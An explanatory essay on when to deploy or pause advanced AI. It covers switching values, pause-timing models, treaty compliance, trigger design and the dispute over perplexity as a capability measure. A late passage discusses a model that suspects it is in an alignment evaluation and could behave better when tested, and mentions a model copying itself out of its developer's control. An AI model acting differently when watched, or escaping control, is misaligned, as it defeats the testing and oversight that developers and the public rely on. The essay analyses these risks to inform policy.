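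The mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave future people out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that the restriction works as a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour rushing ahead and then, when critics object, say that he was only showing what follows from one moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally, and says that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first.

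In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that he wouldn't argue that this moral view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that when ethics is complicated it helps to study one part at a time. He also conceded that people may well misuse the paper. His reply is a reason to do the research, but not to use its numbers in a decision, because a decision based on the whole view could differ from one based on a single part.

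Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He doesn't expect an average person to accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. People care about their children, about strangers and about whether the world goes on. Bostrom's paper does discuss concern for family, but Bostrom expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

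Commenters on the forum disagreed about how much people care beyond that. One pointed to falling birth rates, to how people save, and to a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Another argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The survey and the birth rates suggest that people don't give future generations great weight, but neither shows that people would accept a large chance of dying themselves.

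A commenter objected that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Jones's planner likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the death of 10% of the population. Jones raises this limitation himself and says that people who reject the equivalence might set lower limits.

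Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match, and that the second deal also produces extreme inequality between those who live and those who die. Both points are reasons to dislike the second deal, but they don't address the first, where the calculation still leaves out the loss of all later generations.

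Häggström wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but surgeons ask for the patient's consent before operating. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform the decision no matter who makes it, and that the processes that settle it probably won't be the most legitimate ones.

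People have different switching values, so a single limit for humanity hides disagreements, and consent matters more than it otherwise would. In Jones's first model, the poorer person's limit was 4% a year and the richer person's was 0.8%. Bostrom finds that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk.

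One reader in the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that Jones assumes the same growth for everyone, when AI would benefit some people far more than others. The reader also thought the numbers added nothing, because so many are unknown or matters of opinion, and that Jones could have made his point in words. Another reader thought it absurd to judge the future by how today's humans value wealth, when digital minds might value it quite differently.

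Jones says that he aims to see how the answer changes with the assumptions, and he doesn't claim to have found the right limit. The numbers help with this, because few people would guess from a verbal argument that infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about 2 percentage points while a halved death rate raises it by 24. The objection about unequal benefits is harder to answer, because a person whose consumption doesn't grow gets nothing in return for the risk unless AI also lengthens their life.

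All three models also need a fixed level of AI risk to compare building the AI with not building it, but in practice people can spend money to reduce that risk. Jones's 2025 model starts from a 1% risk and assumes that spending a full year's GDP on safety would reduce it to 0.75%. Even with so small a reduction, the model's approximate rule favours some spending if the initial risk is above about a third of 1%. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending, the best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

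Waiting may also lower the risk. Jones says it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk can't fall any further, and only then to apply calculations like his. So if a short delay could halve the risk with little loss, someone who puts today's risk at 4%, just under his limit of 4.9%, would be wrong to conclude that people should build now.

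## What must be true for a pause to reduce risk

Even someone who accepts the risk of building advanced AI has to decide when to launch it. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but other dangers continue while they work. Binder's 2021 model is about the simplest version of this tradeoff. Suppose that war, pandemics and other causes drive humanity extinct at a constant rate m per year. Suppose also that launching superintelligence after t years kills everyone with probability x and otherwise secures humanity's future. The chance of a good outcome is

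e^(−mt) × (1 − x).

Waiting pays as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − x, grows by a larger percentage each year than m. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises the result in the same way: the best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If safety work reduces x at a constant rate k, people should wait while

x > m ÷ (k + m).

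With k at 10% a year and m at 0.1%, they should wait until the risk is down to about 1%.

In the deploy-or-pause example, a year's pause cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, so the chance of a safe launch rises from 96% to 98%, or by about 2.1%. If background dangers replace the fixed cost C, the pause is worthwhile when m is below about 2.1% a year. An extinction rate of 0.1% is far below that. But on Bostrom's figures, the average living person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A developer who wants humanity to survive should pause. A developer who wants the people alive today to live to see a successful launch should deploy, even if the two agree completely about p and r. (If the risk falls steadily, the second developer would do slightly better with a pause of two or three months.)

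### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom's timing model has the same structure, but the background loss is ordinary death, at 2.5% a year before the launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. To maximise life expectancy, people should wait while

x > (2.5% − 0.07%) ÷ (k + 2.5%).

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

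| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
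| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

If a risk starts at 50% and falls by 99% a year, it is about 0.5% after one year, and waiting longer can reduce it very little. If it falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so more people die during the wait than the lower risk saves. The longest worthwhile delays occur at rates between these two, where each year of waiting still helps but it takes many years to make the risk small.

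Slower safety progress therefore justifies a longer pause only up to a point. With a starting risk of 50%, slowing progress from 50% to 10% a year lengthens the best pause from 3.9 to 9.4 years, but if progress is below about 2.3% a year, the best pause is zero.

(One published cell looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper gives a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for 80%. The formula gives about 31 years.)

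When safety research progresses slowly, the best delay also depends heavily on values. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, because the centuries of extra life that justified an early launch now count for much less. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. With progress of 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years with or without discounting, and 1.5 years if life would also be twice as good. People who disagree about how much the future counts could still agree on a pause if they thought safety research was progressing quickly.

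Bostrom expects safety work to progress moderately until a system capable of general intelligence exists. Researchers can then work on the real system, so he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, and fairly fast progress for another year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. An earlier pause would use up the delay while safety work was slower.

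### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Binder and Bostrom treat the launch as a single event. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads the danger over a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard, measured here per month, is

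(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates every month, including during a pause. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model. Its total depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes, so slowing down doesn't reduce it. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

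A month's pause is then worthwhile if, as in Binder's comparison, the knowledge gained multiplied by the hazard still ahead exceeds the hazard of standing still. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start of the takeoff period, a month of ordinary safety research reduces that hazard by about 0.119, while standing still adds 0.002. By month 15.9 the reduction no longer exceeds the addition, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

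Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. The ceiling keeps the hazard at or below 4.92% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. The limit ensures that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to commit to both before anyone knows how much protection safety research will provide.

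### How productive safety research has to be

The necessary productivity follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, at which rate a catastrophe would take 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan's central estimate (the "fitted value"), each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them take 17.2 months.
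4. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. The research must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

Below 0.57, the company cannot keep both promises under any plan. At exactly 0.57, it would have to spend all 30 months on safety research and would have no computing power left to develop the final model, so a workable plan requires a value above 0.57.

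Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then the company has four times as much, and development that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth. The rest goes to safety research. Development also brings back step hazard, which doubles the final model's hazard, so that hazard must be halved once more. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

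The switching value for the productivity of safety research is therefore between 0.57 and 0.69. Nobody has shown whether a better-designed plan could work for values in that range.

These fractions are relative to the fitted value, at which a month of safety research at the company's usual level (5% of its computing power) removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes 64%. At 0.57 of the fitted value, a year removes about 45%, and at 0.69, about 51%. If the 50% in the deploy-or-pause example described a year of research at the usual level, it would fall between these two.

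At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose a milder plan, under which customers lose 4.1%. Evidence about productivity is therefore quite valuable, even if it doesn't change whether the promises can be kept.

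A regulator who can't keep both promises may still have good reason to pause. At a quarter of the fitted value, Gan finds that a 12-month pause near the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, still lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 20 points. Enforcing the ceiling at that productivity raises it by about 20 points. The company has to slow down so much that it falls 52 months behind, and a lower hazard over so many extra months adds up to more danger. (Both comparisons hold the full-speed probability at 75%.)

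### Which assumptions move the bounds

Gan's main inputs are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk at full speed, that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and that a system of government risk caps would reduce the risk to about 40%. To get the fitted value, Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to that same level.

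The table shows how the two bounds change under other assumptions, as multiples of each version's fitted value.

| Assumption | No plan works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5%, with the ceiling rescaled | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
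| Half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, far below 75%. The bounds in the second row stay the same at lower full-speed risks only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. The final model's hazard is then still 57 times the ceiling, and the lab still needs 5.8 halvings. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the rescaled ceiling is about 0.3% a month for each company, much stricter than the 1% that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the necessary productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 at that risk, and to about 0.11 at a full-speed risk of 5%.

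The last row matters more to the plan itself. If half of what researchers learn from early models doesn't carry over to the strongest ones, learn-then-replay fails even at the fitted value. Anyone who wants to know whether the plan would work should therefore study how well safety methods transfer to stronger models before refining the 75%.

Transfer also affects when to pause. If knowledge carries over fully and productivity is constant, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If half the knowledge is lost and productivity triples, the best time is month 9.2, which fits Bostrom's argument for a later pause. But the later pause lowers the risk by 48 points and the immediate one by 45, so waiting gains only 3 points and could lose many more if the opportunity to pause passed.

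### A pause in which nobody learns anything

If safety research produces nothing, a company that merely slows down increases the risk, because it spends longer at every level of capability. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power throughout raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A 12-month full stop at the start instead lowers the probability by 4.7 points, from 75% to about 70%. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. The pause adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the first model is fairly safe, while the faster passage removes 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the model on hold is dangerous enough that the pause raises the risk.

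It would be unwise to count on those 4.7 points, because they depend on the assumption that an advance in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Bostrom says a pause could backfire if hardware and algorithms improve during it and cause explosive advances when it ends. And if computing power didn't grow during the pause, stopping without learning anything would only add risk. A pause is much easier to defend if it produces useful safety research.

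### Rivals who keep going

Bostrom's list also includes the possibility that development continues elsewhere. In a second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and is half as productive at safety research. If the leader stops, the rival takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes.

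| What the two countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months, and all danger ends when the first one finishes | 7% |
| Both pause for 24 months, and each is dangerous until it finishes | 79% |

All but the last row assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can defend against the other country's. In this model, whether the rival also pauses makes little difference in the first year, so its refusal is a weak argument against a 12-month pause. The rival's agreement matters for a longer pause, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken.

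The last two rows differ only in when the danger is assumed to end, but this determines whether two years of mutual restraint reduce the risk greatly or hardly at all. Gan uses the more favourable version as the baseline and states that this is an assumption, not a result. Anyone who uses the 7% to argue for a treaty needs a reason to believe that the first country to finish could protect the world from the second.

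A racing rival can also make a helpful domestic rule harmful. Gan's risk ceiling lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the analysis leaves out the rival, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when the rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at the end, when capability is high, and gives the rival time to build equally dangerous systems.

### Whether both sides would comply

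Each country in a mutual pause would be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other side finds out in time, both race and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating is then unattractive if the chance of being caught in time is at least

1 − (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, inspectors with that budget need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of finding a secret programme. The agreement can therefore last only while a country that cheated would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

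The rival's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later can advance faster. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.9 months and the agreement can no longer hold, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. In this model, catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze computing power would keep it constant.

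The switching value of 18.9 months comes from invented payoffs and is sensitive to the assumed risks. When Gan replaces those risks with the ones from the takeoff scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather stay paused than enter a race with such a high risk of catastrophe, so its threat to restart isn't credible and the rival has no reason to fear getting caught. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the agreement lasts a tenth of a month because the gains from cooperating are too small to justify inspections.

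A pause would be even harder for countries with similar computing power. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the assumed price of inspections. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. In Gan's model, a pause that long would hold for its full length only if inspections were much cheaper or computing power were limited in some way.

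### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies have begun to slow down in small ways. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident prompted the decision.

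The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. Such a large difference is plausible because one company delayed one stage of one model. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the others can reach the same capabilities soon afterwards.

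The difference matters a great deal in Gan's first model, where a pause stops capability progress. At the fitted value, six weeks of ordinary safety research before progress resumed would remove about 11% of later hazard, while two or three days would remove less than 1%. Neither figure includes every benefit the delay might have, since better security could make Anthropic's next model safer without postponing anything.

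Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates such waits using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by 126 days. The delays can add up because the wait recurs with every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so the total is still well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

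Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He argues that very small risks require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Under Gan's formula, whether two years is enough depends on how productive safety research is and how high the risk is to begin with. Suppose the whole frontier paused at the start of the takeoff period, with computing power standing still and safety research continuing at its usual level. At the fitted value for research productivity, a risk of 75% would fall to 40% after one year and 18% after two, and it would take almost four years to reach 5%. Reaching 5% in two years would require either safety research about 1.8 times as productive as the fitted value or a lower initial risk. If the risk started at 25%, two years at the fitted value would reduce it to about 4%.

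## Turning a threshold into a trigger for action

A developer who knows that pausing is better when p is above 2% still has to notice when p crosses that threshold and be ready to pause. Planners prepare for this by naming the assumption that the current plan depends on, choosing a measure that shows whether it still holds (a signpost), setting the level at which they will act (a trigger), and deciding beforehand what they will do.

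### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed one version of this for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, and keep those whose failure would force a significant change in it.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
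3. Choose signposts for each vulnerable assumption.
4. Define shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if the planners would welcome it).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes the assumptions to watch as "load-bearing" and vulnerable. Switching values give a numerical test for both properties. In the deploy-or-pause example, the background loss B isn't load-bearing because it has no switching value. The fraction r is load-bearing, but it isn't vulnerable if everyone agrees that it is between 40% and 60%.

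Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Cheap Soviet gas could have undercut them, but an informal European agreement limited Soviet supplies to 35% of the market. Shell's planners thought a political thaw would end that agreement, so they looked for people who might lead one, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. Shell had already hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half the price of six months before. (This is a success story that people picked out afterwards, so it shows how the method works better than how often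 it works.)

A good signpost must be unambiguous and genuine. The Army assumed that the United States would keep its main role in maintaining global stability. If United Nations troops stepped into the next conflict instead, that would be some evidence against the assumption, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven such cases in a row would not settle the question. A signpost isn't genuine if somebody can fake it, as when a bank robber threatens people with an unloaded gun.

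Planners can also use the method to decide whether to act now or wait. They can wait if the signpost will give them enough warning to complete the action, or if they can act quickly enough after the assumption has failed without warning. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider each failure separately, because ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. This keeps the work manageable, but it can miss failures that arise from a combination of assumptions, which scenario discovery looks for. Separate alarms for a low p and a low r would miss the earlier case of p = 3% with r = 30%, but an alarm on the product p × r would catch it. A PRIM box that includes the combination would also catch it, and planners could treat that box as one more assumption to watch.

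### Adaptive pathways and the last moment to decide

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, extended the idea from a single plan to a sequence of actions. Each action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives and planners have to switch to another action. They draw the possible routes like a metro map. In one illustrative map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would meet the targets for only about another five years, while A or D would meet them for the rest of the century. Planners can therefore see that if they choose B, they will have to switch again soon afterwards.

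A tipping point marks a missed goal, but another action isn't always better beyond it, as the Colorado River study found in its driest futures. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) also describes opportunity tipping points, which are closer to switching values. One example is the point where the benefits of a new action begin to exceed its costs.

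For either kind, the planners count back from the tipping point by the lead time, the time needed to prepare and carry out the next action. This gives the decision node, the latest moment they can choose that action and have it working in time, so the signal has to arrive before then.

The Netherlands uses this approach to prepare for floods and droughts. Its Delta Programme appointed ten experts to watch for signs that the national plan needs to change. Their signposts include the global average sea level, because it varies less from year to year than the level along the Dutch coast and should show an acceleration sooner. They also track how often the storm surge barriers close. Closures depend on many things besides the sea level, but Haasnoot and colleagues expect performance measures like this to convince decision makers more easily. A signpost has to be measurable, timely and reliable,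 but it also has to convince the people who must act on it and fit the way their organisations make decisions.

The first warnings concerned faster sea-level rise and heavier rain. The sea-level warning led the programme to commission more research, but not yet to change what it was building. A response as cheap as research can have a very early trigger.

AI developers face a similar choice of signposts. Serious accidents would convince almost everyone, but waiting for a catastrophe means acting too late. Tests of what a model can do give an earlier warning, but the meaning of their results is easier to dispute.

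### Why the trigger should differ from the switching value

Suppose the developer releases a stronger version of the system every month. The other inputs stay at their base values, so the switching value is still 2%. For the newest version p is 0.5%, so deploying is right, but p rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. There are three reasons not to wait for a reading of 2%.

Moving staff to safety research and renegotiating contracts takes three months, during which p rises by another 0.6 percentage points. The developer therefore has to make the decision by the time p reaches 1.4%.

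**Measurement error.** Suppose the test for p reads too high or too low by an unknown amount that stays the same from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the trigger is a reading of 1.4%, the pause will start late half the time.

**Unequal costs.** Suppose that each month too early costs 0.1 units, a little more than a twelfth of the cost of a year's delay. Each month too late costs 0.5, because customers come to depend on a system and it is hard to withdraw. Lowering the trigger slightly saves 0.5 units a month if the pause would have been late and wastes 0.1 if it would have been early. The two balance when the chance of being late is

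0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

With normally distributed errors, that takes a margin of 0.97 standard deviations. The best trigger is therefore a reading of

2% − (3 × 0.2%) − (0.97 × 0.3%) = 1.11%.

| Trigger (test reading) | Chance that the pause starts late | Average loss from bad timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the switching value | 98% | 1.51 units |
| 1.4%, allowing for reaction time | 50% | 0.36 units |
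| 1.11%, allowing for all three | 17% | 0.22 units |

A developer who used the switching value as the trigger would lose about 1.5 units on average, more than the cost of a year's delay. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for reaction time.

The trigger can also be higher than the decision point. If acting a month too early were five times as bad as acting a month too late, the trigger would be about 1.7%. So people who agree on the switching value can still choose different triggers if they disagree about which mistake is worse.

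The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of better preparation. If the developer prepared enough to start a pause within one month, the trigger could rise to 1.51%, which allows two more months of releases. Halving the test's error instead would raise the trigger to about 1.25% and halve the average loss. But if p rose by 0.5 percentage points a month, the decision point would be 0.5%, which is p's current value. No signpost could then give enough warning, and the developer would have to start preparing immediately.

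(If the test's errors varied independently from month to month, one unusually high reading could set off the trigger too soon. The developer would do better to average several readings.)

### Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Nobody has a test that measures p directly, so AI companies test for capability instead. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels that call for stricter safeguards, and commit to halting or withholding deployment if those safeguards are missing.

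In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the levels are "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High capability in an area such as biology, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In effect, OpenAI set the trigger below the threshold, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

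Mengesha mainly criticizes the companies for setting these triggers for their own use, one type of hazard at a time. Separate triggers miss combinations of hazards. The companies have no explicit trigger, for example, for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Anthropic also allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of stating such a condition openly, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment.

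A test can also become less useful for comparing models as their scores rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, where a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. A company that had set a trigger in that range would have been reacting largely to noise.

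Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

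Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is 4% × 10%, or 0.4%. A trigger set at 1% would not go off, although the rate in ordinary use could be as high as 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.4%. The margin above wouldn't help much either, because it was calculated for a test that is as likely to overestimate the rate as to underestimate it.

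The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, since a model can consider that possibility and still act as it would have anyway. But a developer can't tell from a clean result alone whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, so the result doesn't meet Dewar and colleagues' requirement that a signpost be genuine.

### The dispute over perplexity

One way to reduce this problem is to measure a model before it has learned to act as an assistant. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of that kind in November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If q is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

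loss = the average of −ln q, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, roughly speaking, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

The proposal has all the parts of a trigger. Developers would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, even though competitors can learn from them.

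Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. A commenter quoted there prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a company trained a better model on the same chips, it would stay within a limit on chips, but the new model's perplexity would be lower.

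Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply.

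There is some evidence on how much a limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used an index that combines many capability tests to study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

Suppose companies set a perplexity limit one year of frontier progress short of a dangerous level of capability. At 52% of the usual speed, progress would use up that margin in about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the confidence interval. The limit would delay the danger, but a developer who treated it as permanent would eventually pass the dangerous level while staying within the limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. If those companies couldn't lower perplexity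 any further, they would probably put more effort into other improvements, so the margin could run out sooner.

Kaplan's objections are therefore strong against a fixed limit on perplexity alone, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, and tighten the limit as later training improves. Gaming is harder to fix, since a company under commercial pressure has a reason to look for whatever the combined measure leaves out. Kaplan says Anthropic is eager to work on shared measures, so the two companies disagree more about which signpost to use than about whether to have one.

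### Scenario discovery in AI policy

No published study appears to have run PRIM on a model of whether to deploy advanced AI or pause. Some existing models already produce the cases needed to do so. An analyst could take Jones's 10 million runs of the safety-spending model, mark as cases of interest those in which the best level of spending was zero, and use PRIM to look for the conditions they share. Governments could then choose signposts for those conditions.

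So far, this work consists mostly of proposals. Mengesha recommends robust decision making because companies and regulators that can't agree on probabilities can still say how they would respond to a given event. Others have suggested building an open exploratory model of AI governance that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans. Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenario analysis. They mention exploratory scenario modelling and assumption-based planning as possible supplements to current work on how AI spreads through the economy, although RAND itself pioneered both methods.

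These researchers differ on how firmly to fix the response in advance. Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and quickly mastered benchmarks that were meant to challenge them for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They add that people dispute the significance of each milestone when it arrives, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

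Mengesha proposes firmer commitments. A public authority would keep a register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would give the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. Participants could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed too little when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. Companies that can't see one another's plans may hold back for a similar reason.

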